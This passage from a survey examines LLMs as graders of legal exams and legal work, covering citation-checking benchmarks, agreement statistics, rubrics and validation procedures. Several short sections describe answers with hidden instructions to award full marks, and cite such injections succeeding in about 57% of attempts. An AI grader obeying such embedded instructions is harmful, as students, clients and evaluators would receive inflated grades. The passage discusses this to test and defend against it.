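This disagreement explains nearly all of the difference in consistency between the human and LLM panels. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely. On the five answers about the refrigerators, it was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the models. On the ten answers to the other two questions, it was 0.75 for both groups. The models were therefore more consistent overall because they agreed with the majority on one question, and a benchmark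 that reported only their 0.77 would have made them look like better markers.

All three models noted the missing section in their comments on each of the three disputed answers, but treated its absence as less serious than the strict examiner did. The models' more lenient view may be the better one. The risk is that a law school or firm might take agreement among several models as independent confirmation, when a reasonable examiner would have failed the same answers. The usual practice of choosing the grader that agrees best with a human panel increases this risk because it favours models that share the majority's view. However, three disputed answers and a single dissenting examiner are too few to establish that models side with majorities in general.

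### Citations that exist but do not support the argument

A citation can be genuine and still mislead, so a reader needs answers to five separate questions before relying on one. The examples in the table come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) and *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026).

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | A brief gives a volume and page number at which there is no case |
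| Is the quotation accurate? | The brief replaces "carve-outs" with "exclusions" inside quotation marks |
| Does the authority support the proposition? | A lawyer cites a real defamation case for a requirement that the decision does not discuss |
| Is it still good law in this jurisdiction? | An answer applies the *Casey* test to abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* |
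| Is contrary authority missing? | An answer cites a 30-day deadline for appeals but not the rule that gives some parties 60 days |

Ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions with a lookup tool that compares citations with more than 18 million known ones. Writing for the organisation, Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool does not check whether the case supports the argument, and recommends reading the case to find out.

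Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could take on more of the work. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. Some citations now led to no case, and others paired one case's name with another's reference. The researchers also changed page numbers, replaced a word or two in quotations, and altered what a brief claimed a court had decided. They added 300 model-written summaries of court decisions, checked each one by hand, and found that only 42 were accurate.

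The models then had to find the errors in a test set of 390 excerpts. Working as agents, they could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and choose their next step, up to 30 steps. The table gives the recall and precision of three of the six systems.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall: name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
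| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall: misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall: all errors, including page numbers | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

Without access to sources, GPT-5 found far fewer of the errors, only 58.2%. Wrong page numbers remained the hardest to detect, and GPT-5 found about half of them. One reason is that many freely available decisions lack the official page numbers, which commercial databases such as Westlaw hold. A more capable model would face the same obstacle.

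At a recall of 84.4%, the system still misses about one error in six. If a brief contains five errors and the system finds each independently with that probability, it has about a 43% chance of finding all five. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, which made up roughly six in ten of its warnings. The proportion would probably be higher in an ordinary brief, which would contain fewer real errors. Reviewers may stop taking warnings seriously if most are false alarms. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database. Of the 132 correct citations in the test set that a CourtListener lookup could not find, Gemini flagged 65.9% as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude 10.9%.

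The test was also easier than real work in that half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Even so, GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the tests, sometimes before it had checked everything. However, the systems also found more than ten genuine mistakes by the original lawyers, mostly misspelt names and wrong numbers.

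Of the 1,107 errors in the dataset, 158 cite a case that does not exist, and in another 189 the name and the reference belong to different cases. A perfect lookup tool that also compared names would find these 347 errors, or 31% of the total. It would report the other 69% as verified because they involve real cases with the right names. Liu and colleagues chose this mix of errors, so the percentages do not describe actual court filings. But a lawyer who sees "20 of 20 citations verified" could easily assume that quotations and content were checked too.

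Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should check whether each important claim in an answer has legal warrant, instead of treating a real and relevant source as a sign that the answer is reliable. To have warrant, a claim needs a source that exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts and the jurisdiction, is current, and has the legal force that the answer attributes to it. An answer that presents a dissenting opinion as binding, for instance, fails the last requirement.

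The paper's main example is a person who lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer that says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure looks sound, because the rule exists, covers appeals in civil cases and sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file. A grader that compared the answer with the cited rule would find that they matched, because the problem lies in a provision the answer never mentions.

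To test their categories, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six legal questions. All 18 passed the checks for existence and relevance. Each question had one answer that confidently applied a general rule or accepted the questioner's premise, and five of those six lacked warrant. The sixth repeated the 30-day answer, which was correct this time because the questioner had lost to a private company. Because the researchers designed the answers to separate the categories, the pilot shows that an answer can pass some checks and fail others, but not how often this happens in practice. Blanket refusals did not solve the problem, because they also withheld information that the law clearly supported.

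The text of a decision cannot show whether it is still good law, because that depends on later events. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Free Law Project was still building a free one in November 2026. The test by Liu and colleagues did not cover whether decisions were still good law. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a similar problem with internet standards, which are sometimes replaced by new versions. They gave LLM graders answers that cited an outdated standard, along with descriptions of the old and new versions. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each recognised 23 of 24 outdated citations, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 17. When the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standards as being in force because it was missing the replacements,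 Gemini recognised one outdated citation, and GPT-5.5 and Claude recognised nine each.

Warning these three models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost detections, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had only updated. Internet standards are much simpler than case law, so the numbers do not apply to legal work. The weakness probably still matters there, because legal databases also have gaps, and a grader that relies on such a database will pass the citations that the database gets wrong.

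Omitted contrary authority is the hardest of the five to detect. A tool that checks a brief's citations cannot find a case that the brief leaves out. It would have to research the legal question afresh and then assess whether any case it found was important enough to mention. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults can still read well and cite only real cases, and recognising a harmful concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

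### Length, style and problems the grader cannot solve

LLM graders also respond to features that have little to do with legal quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which LLM graders preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, favoured longer ones, and gave weight to formatting and signs of authority. These experiments did not concern law, but legal writing has many such features, including formal language, headings and citations. Nagl cites studies in which human markers also gave higher marks to law exams that were longer, used more legal jargon or had more legible handwriting.

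Marks for style can also depend heavily on the choice of grader. When Raina and colleagues had the human rights assessments rated for conciseness on a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.7's ratings were on average 0.54 points below the students' and DeepSeek V4 Pro's were 0.44 points above, so the two models were almost a full point apart on the same texts. Text inside an answer can also manipulate the grader.

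A more basic limit is the grader's own knowledge, especially when it has no reference answer. Nagl cites research in which models that were better at solving problems were also better at grading them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, warns that models from the same family can miss the same errors, so a grader can approve mistakes that neither it nor the model being graded can detect.

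An LLM grader can miss many more errors if it shares the misconceptions that caused them. Suppose a draft contains ten legal errors. A grader that detects 80% of errors, regardless of type, leaves two. A grader that shares the misconceptions behind six of the errors misses those six, so even if it detects 80% of the other four, about seven remain. The two graders' reports would look equally thorough.

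A reference answer reduces this problem. In the human rights study, where the graders could see the court's reasoning, GPT-5.5's grades were the closest of the three to the students' and no more lenient, although it came from the same developer as the model it was grading. The Thai study also suggests that a reference answer helps. Eight of the models it used as graders also took the exam, and the examiners marked their answers without knowing that any came from a machine. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16 points out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast only 8. When they graded with the reference answer, the two did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.62 with the two examiners who formed the majority. Eight models and 15 answers are too few for a firm conclusion.

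## How closely LLM graders and legal experts agree

Legal experts often grade the same answer differently, which limits how closely any LLM grader can agree with them. Nagl describes a study from 1968 in which 17 law professors in the US, working without a scoring guide, all marked the same set of essays. The grades of any one professor had a reliability of 0.58, meaning that differences between the essays accounted for a little over half of the variation in grades. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

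Both figures describe the same marks. Averaging cancels out much of the graders' differences in severity and taste. The formula for averaging raters, applied above to the three students in the human rights study, gives (17 × 0.58) / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96 for the 17 professors. A panel average is a much steadier standard than one expert's grade, but one expert's grade is usually all a student receives.

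In the German mock-exam experiment, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. The markers had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points, and according to *BenGER*, only 42% of their grades were within one point of the script's average. The 6.47-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 marks, so two markers chosen at random would usually be closer. If the marks for each script roughly follow a bell curve, two markers would differ by about two points on average, which is enough to turn a failing 3 into a passing 5.

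A point scheme also helps human markers agree. In another German exam that Nagl cites, grades were spread over 5.25 points among markers without a scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one.

### Results close to human agreement

*BenGER* tested its grader on 45 solutions to 15 German exam-style cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a model alone. Three reviewers graded each solution blind. The main grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average on the solutions people wrote, with or without AI. Its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60.

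Overall, GPT-5.4-mini was as strict as the reviewers, with an average mark within 0.01 points of theirs on the 100-point scale. However, its marks for individual solutions were off by an average of 2.7 points on the 0-to-18 scale. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) tested 27 language models on two sets of German student scripts. The 16 public-law scripts came from a five-hour mock exam, and the 71 criminal-law scripts were take-home papers written over several months. Each model graded every script three times.

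The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scales:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring makes an error of three points count nine times as much as an error of one. In public law, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.91 when it had both the sample solution and the grading rubric. Assistants who graded with the rubric agreed with the course instructor equally well. In criminal law, GPT-5 reached only 0.60.

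The criminal-law task was harder. The scripts averaged about 6,600 words, more than four times the length of the public-law ones, and a legal expert other than the instructor had written the rubric. No figure exists for human agreement on these scripts, so a score of 0.60 might be well below what a second human marker would achieve, or close to it. The public-law result is limited by its small sample of 16 answers to one case. Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary and advise against using such graders for consequential decisions without further validation.

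In *Grading Machines* (2026), Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four final exams at US law schools. Nagl reports that its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had a rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. When one professor regraded a question, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

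For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov and colleagues also combined the grader's decisions on individual criteria into a verdict on each whole answer. GPT-5.4's verdict matched that of the majority of the attorneys on 39 of 45 answers (86.7%). The corresponding human figure was 87.9%.

All three candidate graders in that study agreed least with the attorneys on answers from their own developer's models. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the graders did not favour their own model family. This does not quite follow, because agreement could also be lower if the graders were too lenient on those answers. The false-pass rate for each family would show directly whether they were.

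### When a rubric helps

Al Zubaer and colleagues varied the information that the models received. Each cell shows the weighted kappa with the human grades.

| Information supplied | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
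| Instructions and sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Instructions, rubric and solution | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, although the solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's explicit allocation of points. A sample solution shows what a perfect answer contains, but not how many points to deduct for a missing argument. Part of the improvement over the first row may come from the task-specific instructions, which the minimal prompt also lacked.

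GPT-5.1 did worse with every addition to the prompt, and worst with all the material, so a prompt that works with one model may not work even with the next version of that model. GPT-5-mini also did better with the rubric alone (0.70 in public law) than with the rubric and solution together (0.64).

Cope and colleagues also found no gain from having GPT-5 score each rubric element separately or compare scripts in pairs using the rubric. Nagl cites research outside law in which agreement fell when a language model expanded human-written rubrics.

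### Comparing like with like

Studies often report that an LLM grader agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other. The comparison is frequently unfair because researchers check the grader's marks against a panel's average or majority verdict, but check each expert's marks against another individual expert's.

Suppose a model graded exactly as well as one of the 1968 professors. Its expected correlation would be about 0.58 with another professor and about √(0.58 × 0.96) = 0.75 with the average of the whole panel, because the average contains much less noise. Someone who compared 0.75 with 0.58 would wrongly conclude that the model had outperformed the professors.

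The table shows the comparisons in four legal studies, including *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice tasks. Three experts graded answers to at least 10% of the benchmark's questions in each field. *PLawBench* uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as its grader because, of three candidates, that model's grades correlated best with the experts' grades. The correlations come from Nagl.

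| Study | Grader's agreement | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *BenGER* | 0.76 with the average of three reviewers | 0.63, reliability of one reviewer |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 0.715 with the majority of three attorneys | 0.644 between pairs of attorneys |
| *PLawBench* | 0.72 to 0.86 with the experts | 0.84 to 0.88 between one expert and the panel's average |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law | 0.91 with the instructor | 0.91 between assistants and the instructor |

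Only the last row uses the same yardstick for both, the instructor's grade.

*BenGER*'s published figures allow a fairer comparison between GPT-5.4-mini and a human reviewer. One reviewer's marks have a reliability of 0.63, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.84, so an additional reviewer of the same quality should correlate with that average at about √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation of 0.76 is about the same. This is a good result for the grader, but it does not show that the model is better than a human reviewer, even though comparing 0.76 with 0.63 would suggest so.

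The size of the errors supports a similar conclusion. On the 100-point scale, the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks were 23.9 points apart on average. If the reviewers' marks follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer's mark would differ from the average of the three by about 13 points. GPT-5.4-mini's marks differed from that average by 10.8 points.

The results of *Legal Research Bench* are less clear. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria, and pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. Because three attorneys gave yes-or-no verdicts, this implies that all three agreed on about 75% of the criteria and split two to one on the rest. On average, an attorney therefore agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4. But this comparison favours the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority.

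The best comparison would use GPT-5.4's average agreement with the individual attorneys. Based on the published totals, this could be between 79% and 87.5%, depending on how many of its errors concerned criteria on which the attorneys were split. The human figure of 83.4% is in the middle of that range. That figure is also uncertain, because Drozdov and colleagues describe it as agreement with the majority in their text but as agreement between pairs of attorneys in their table. If the text is right, the comparison is more favourable to GPT-5.4.

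### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether a model can stand in for a member of a human panel. It measures the model and each human against the same people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set one reviewer aside and compare that person's marks, and the model's, with those of the remaining reviewers. Suppose reviewer A gives an answer 10 points, the other two give it 7 and 6, and the model gives it 8. The model is closer to the other two, so it wins this answer. A tie counts as a win for both.
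2. Calculate how often each side wins, and subtract a margin from the human's rate. Suppose that, over 20 answers, the model is at least as close as A on 12 (60%), and A is at least as close as the model on 10 (50%). With a margin of 15 percentage points, the model has to beat 35%. The margin favours the model because it is cheaper than a person.
3. Use a significance test to rule out luck. In this example, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the model has not beaten A, even though it won more answers. With 100 answers and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.005.
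4. Repeat the comparison for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The share of reviewers the model beats is its winning rate, and a rate of at least 50% is a pass.

In *BenGER*, five people shared the blind reviews. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each had a winning rate of 60%, meaning that each matched or beat three of the five reviewers within the margin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat two reviewers and failed the test, as did two open-weight models that beat at most one.

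The researchers also ran the test with the task creator's mark as the standard. The creator knew the intended solution and did not grade blind. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was again 60% on human-written solutions, but it was 0% on model-written ones. The other five graders' winning rates also fell on model-written solutions. This is a concern for benchmarks, where nearly all answers come from models.

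The samples are too small to support firm conclusions in either direction. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers per reviewer, but the *BenGER* reviewers had 7 to 21. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 60% rate runs from 15% to 95%. If the result for one reviewer had gone the other way, the rate would have been 40% and the model would have failed. The researchers call the pass a promising direction, not an established result.

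The 0% is uncertain for the same reason. Five people shared the reviewing of 15 model-written solutions, each reviewed three times, which comes to nine reviews per person. With so few, a model has to win almost every comparison to reach statistical significance, so even a good grader could easily score 0%. But the grader's correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76. On whether the result was correct, it fell from 0.76 to 0.62. These figures don't depend on a significance threshold, and they suggest that the grader was worse at marking other models' work.

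A pass also means less when the human reviewers disagree widely. Nagl reports that the grader in *LEXam*, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed the test against three experts whose weighted kappa with one another was only 0.49. A model can replace a member of such a panel without making the grades worse, but the panel's grades may not have been good enough to begin with. The test also ignores the direction of errors. A model that is two points too generous and one that is two points too strict can have the same winning rate, although only the generous one lets defective work through.

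### Expert scores as a weak standard

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys ordered answers better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them with a rubric, which raises a more basic doubt about using their scores as the standard. The 51 practising attorneys evaluated answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels of quality, under instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity.

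For some tasks, a lawyer scored the answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. For others, the lawyer saw two answers at a time and chose the better one. Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' verdicts on each task into a ranking of the three levels. The rankings from pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for those from rubric scores. A pairwise choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

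The lawyers' individual choices were much less reliable than the combined rankings. They chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and gave the better answer a higher rubric score in 54.2% of comparisons. As with the 17 professors, combining many unreliable verdicts produced a fairly reliable result.

Length may explain much of the advantage of pairwise comparison, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that share applies to the whole experiment, lawyers would succeed about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly better than the rubric's 54%. But longer legal answers may be better, since exceptions and ambiguities take space to discuss.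 Length may also have helped the rubric scores.

The rubrics failed partly because most of their criteria did not separate the three quality levels. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. This may be a weakness of these particular rubrics. It may also reflect how the researchers created the levels, since telling a model to write with less nuance does not necessarily make it omit a point that earns credit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a rubric can detect a missing exception or a wrong limitation period.

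GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, and its rankings correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.20 for rubric scores and 0.38 for pairwise choices. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer, with 0.24 and 0.61. These averages are rough because each ranking had only three places, but they are far below the correlations from the exam studies. When a rubric barely distinguishes good work from mediocre work even when experienced lawyers apply it, close agreement with their scores would not make a model a good grader.

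Grading is even harder without a reference answer. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) developed a method for checking answers to questions about contracts. An LLM splits an answer into separate statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then lists any important points the answer left out. Interviews with four lawyers had suggested that they review answers in much the same way.

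One of their examples asks about the payment terms in a services contract. The model found that the answer made two correct and relevant statements and one irrelevant one, and omitted the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer pays late. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/3, as is the F1 score, which serves as the relevance score. The correctness score is 100% because it compares only correct with incorrect statements. A reader who saw only the correctness score would not know that the answer omitted the supplier's main remedy.

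The relevance scores correlated with those of legal experts at 0.37 on the company's own contracts and 0.35 on contracts from LegalBench, a public dataset. These correlations were weak, though higher than those of every other method in the comparison. For correctness, Nagl gives correlations of 0.26 and 0.70. These figures are unstable because most answers were fully correct, so the grades for a few wrong ones have a large effect. The grader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models might do better.

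A grader can also have a relatively high agreement rate with experts while barely distinguishing good answers from bad ones. On the LegalBench contracts, one off-the-shelf tool matched the experts' relevance scores 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the new method, but the correlation between the tool's scores and the experts' was only 0.08. Enguehard and colleagues explain that such tools gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score, which is often right when many of the answers are good.

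The method worked better as an aid to people. Nagl reports that the lawyers' agreement with each other on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they reviewed answers divided into statements.

When a person and a model disagree, either can be wrong. Cope and colleagues examined the largest differences between GPT-5 and the professors and found errors by both. In *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for work on legal briefs, experts rated the LLM grader's scores above human ones. Researchers' labels for levels of agreement also need checking. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, presents a kappa of 0.45 as substantial agreement, but values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate on the most widely used scale.

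### Accurate rankings and inaccurate grades

A high agreement score can hide a consistent tendency to mark too high or too low. GPT-5 graded the 16 public-law scripts in *GradeLegal* three times each, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. But the error rates that Al Zubaer and colleagues report imply that 29 of the 48 grades (about 60%) were too high, 13 of them by at least two points. Fourteen were exactly right and five were too low.

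Weighted kappa is not very sensitive to such errors when the scripts differ widely in quality. The instructor's marks ranged from 1 to 15, with a standard deviation of 3.9. A grader that marked every script one point too high would still have a weighted kappa of about 0.97. If it marked every script three points too high, its kappa would be about 0.77, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. Correlation would be 1 in both cases, because adding the same number to every mark does not change it.

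In criminal law, where GPT-5's weighted kappa was 0.60, its errors were larger and went in both directions. Its grades were at least two points too low in 30% of cases and at least two points too high in 28%. Only 12% matched the human grade exactly.

Graders with errors of this kind can still rank AI systems well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared 15 models on questions from ten areas of Colombian law. A rubric-based LLM grader and human experts who scored the answers blind each ranked the models in nearly the same order as the benchmark's main measure of correctness, with rank correlations above 0.88. In *BenGER*, the main grader's ranking of 12 systems correlated at 0.92 or higher with each of the other five graders' rankings.

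The choice of metric still matters. Manrique and colleagues also automatically scored how relevant answers were to the question. Models that scored higher on relevance tended to score lower on correctness (rank correlation −0.46), so a buyer who chose a system by its relevance score would have been more likely to end up with one of the less accurate models.

Rankings of systems are more reliable than individual grades because random errors shrink when many grades are averaged. GPT-5.4-mini's marks in *BenGER* were off by an average of 10.8 points out of 100. If the errors are independent, averaging over the 581 cases in the larger of the benchmark's two exam sets reduces the random error in a system's score to about 0.6 points, while the best and worst systems were 26 points apart. Averaging does not remove a bias towards one system's style, because that error is the same in every grade.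 It also does not reduce the error in the single grade a student or client receives.

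## Validating an LLM grader before standalone use

An LLM grader that works without human review needs stronger evidence than one that assists an examiner, because nobody will correct its individual mistakes. Nagl proposes seven safeguards for graders of legal exams:

- a rubric written for the task
- a quotation from the answer to support every credit
- probes, which are test answers whose correct outcome the tester knows in advance
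- repeated runs
- calibration against independent human grades
- escalation to the examiner
- a record of how each grade came about

In Nagl's design, an examiner still reads every script and decides the grade. Standalone use removes that protection, so the remaining safeguards have to make up for it. Each has some support in examination law or in research, though much of that research comes from outside law, and the combination is new and untested. Nagl also builds LLM graders and acknowledges that this may bias the survey in their favour.

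The table puts the tests in the order in which an organisation would carry them out.

| Step | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the tolerable errors | A grader that can rank AI systems but is too unreliable to release advice |
| 2. Fix the rubric | Missing alternatives, undefined cardinal errors, ambiguous criteria |
| 3. Run probes | Credit for padding, for invented authority or for reasoning that the answer lacks |
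| 4. Repeat the grading | Marks that depend on chance, on the rubric's wording or on the choice of model |
| 5. Compare with blind expert grades on new tasks | Wrong severity, false passes, tuning that works only on familiar questions |
| 6. Retest after every model change | Shifts in severity, changes in ranking, loss of the ability to tell good work from bad |

The order matters because changing one step invalidates the results of later steps. If the comparison with experts leads evaluators to rewrite the rubric, they have to repeat the probes and the comparison.

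### Defining the use and the tolerable errors

Suppose a law firm wants an LLM grader to release research memos without human review. The firm produces 1,000 memos a month, and 100 of them contain a serious defect. A grader with a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 15% would release five defective memos and hold back 135 sound ones. The firm should decide whether it can accept those numbers before testing the grader. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever error rate the tests produce.

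The definition also has to cover the type of work, because good results on one type may not hold for another. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM grader on answers to public law exams and on arguments about real Chinese court cases. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human reviewers' scores on the exam answers, but only 0.31 with lawyers' scores on the case arguments. The grader had a reference answer for each exam question but used three general criteria for the cases, which may explain part of the gap.

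The grader, a version of GPT-5.5, gave the case arguments of GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, 92.8 points out of 100 and those of a Gemini 3 Flash model 73.3. Two lawyers who reviewed ten case prompts per model reversed the order, giving 77.9 points to GPT-5.5 and 85.4 to Gemini. Ten prompts are too few to establish that the grader favoured its own model family, but the exam results alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

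### Fixing the rubric

The rubric must specify in advance which arguments earn credit, which alternative paths are acceptable and which errors are serious enough to fail the work. Nagl recommends yes-or-no criteria, with separate labels for "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed". Without these labels, a candidate who defensibly skipped a step looks the same as one who forgot it. Ordinary software should add up the points, since language models make arithmetic mistakes.

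LLM graders agree with human graders more often when there are fewer labels to choose from. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-72B grade short answers to school science questions. It matched the human label 76% of the time with two labels and 57% with five. Part of that difference comes from the scale itself, because two graders who choose different labels on a five-label scale may choose the same one on a two-label scale.

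The wording of a rubric can change scores substantially. In *LegalScope*, the same 200 case arguments averaged 76.8 points under the first version of the rubric, 56.3 under a stricter version and 71.3 under the final one. One lawyer's scores for these arguments averaged 75.5. The first version came closest to the lawyer's average, but the researchers rejected it because it put about 80% of all scores in the top two levels, making strong systems hard to distinguish. They also used the lawyer's scores to adjust the rubric, so agreement with those scores is not an independent test of the final version.

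Nagl would also require the grader to quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program would then check that the quotation appears in the answer. This catches credit for invented passages, but the grader may still misread a real one, for example when a candidate states a rule only to reject it. A quotation that fails the check is the grading system's error, so the candidate should not lose points for it.

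### Probes with known outcomes

Probes take little work because they need few human grades. An expert prepares the test answers and decides beforehand how far each mark may move. Most of the probes in the table come from Nagl, but the one with a cardinal error was added because of the Polish exam.

| Probe | Required result |
|---|---|
| Empty answer, or an answer to another question | Near zero |
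| Copy of the facts in the question | Near zero |
| Reference answer | High mark |
| Good answer with added padding | No gain |
| Paraphrase with the same legal content | No change |
| Answer with an invented authority added | No gain |
| Answer without its decisive reason | Loss of the credit for that reason |
| Sound alternative path | Credit preserved |
| Early error followed by consistent later steps | Loss only as the examiner's rule on follow-on errors provides |
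| Excellent answer with one cardinal error | Fail |
| Answer with an instruction to award full marks | No gain |

The Thai refrigerator question can be used to test whether a grader gives credit for legal reasoning. An expert takes an answer that deserves full marks and deletes the exception for third parties in good faith, leaving the correct conclusion in place. If the mark barely changes, the grader is rewarding the conclusion. The expert should also decide beforehand how many marks the altered answer should lose, because the Thai examiners disagreed about this.

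A grader has to pass both the probes that should change the mark and the probes that should not. One that gives every answer 88 points will pass every padding and paraphrase test, and one that changes its mark whenever the text changes will detect every missing reason. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proves that the two properties are independent, so a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other. The paper also reports that models that could see only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A grader can therefore reach moderate agreement with humans on such data without assessing the content.

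Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with fixed phrases such as "I don't know", claims that the answer was high quality, and instructions to mark it correct. The grader rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the remaining cases, the answer was only the word "solution", and the grader filled in the missing explanation from the reference answer. An LLM grading legal work against a detailed model solution could make the same mistake, so the validation tests should include answers with no content.

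Stronger attacks succeed far more often. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in answers worked in an average of 56.9% of attempts across rubric-based graders. Passing a probe therefore shows only that the grader resists the attack used in that probe.

The probes can also be faulty. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the accuracy of Deng and colleagues' grader more than any other change, but some replacements altered the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to mark those answers down. In law, swapping "possession" for "ownership" changes the answer, so a lawyer has to confirm that each paraphrase preserves the legal content.

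### Repeated runs and the sources of variation

The same model can give the same answer different marks on different runs. Nagl suggests grading a sample of answers several times, under each version of the rubric and with two models, and then measuring how much of the variation in marks comes from the run, the rubric version, the model and the answer. Ideally, nearly all of it comes from differences between the answers.

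*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is a large analysis of this kind from outside law. Twelve models each graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times per essay.

| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| General severity of the model | 16.7% |
| A model's reaction to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
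| Differences between runs of the same model | 7.8% |

Repeating the grading reduces only the variation between runs, which is the smallest of these sources of error. A single mark from one model typically differed by about 98 points from the average that all the models would give. Averaging ten runs of the same model would reduce this to about 89 points, because the model's severity and its reaction to the essay stay the same. Much of the variation between runs came from a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering that setting makes a grader look more reliable without making its marks more accurate.

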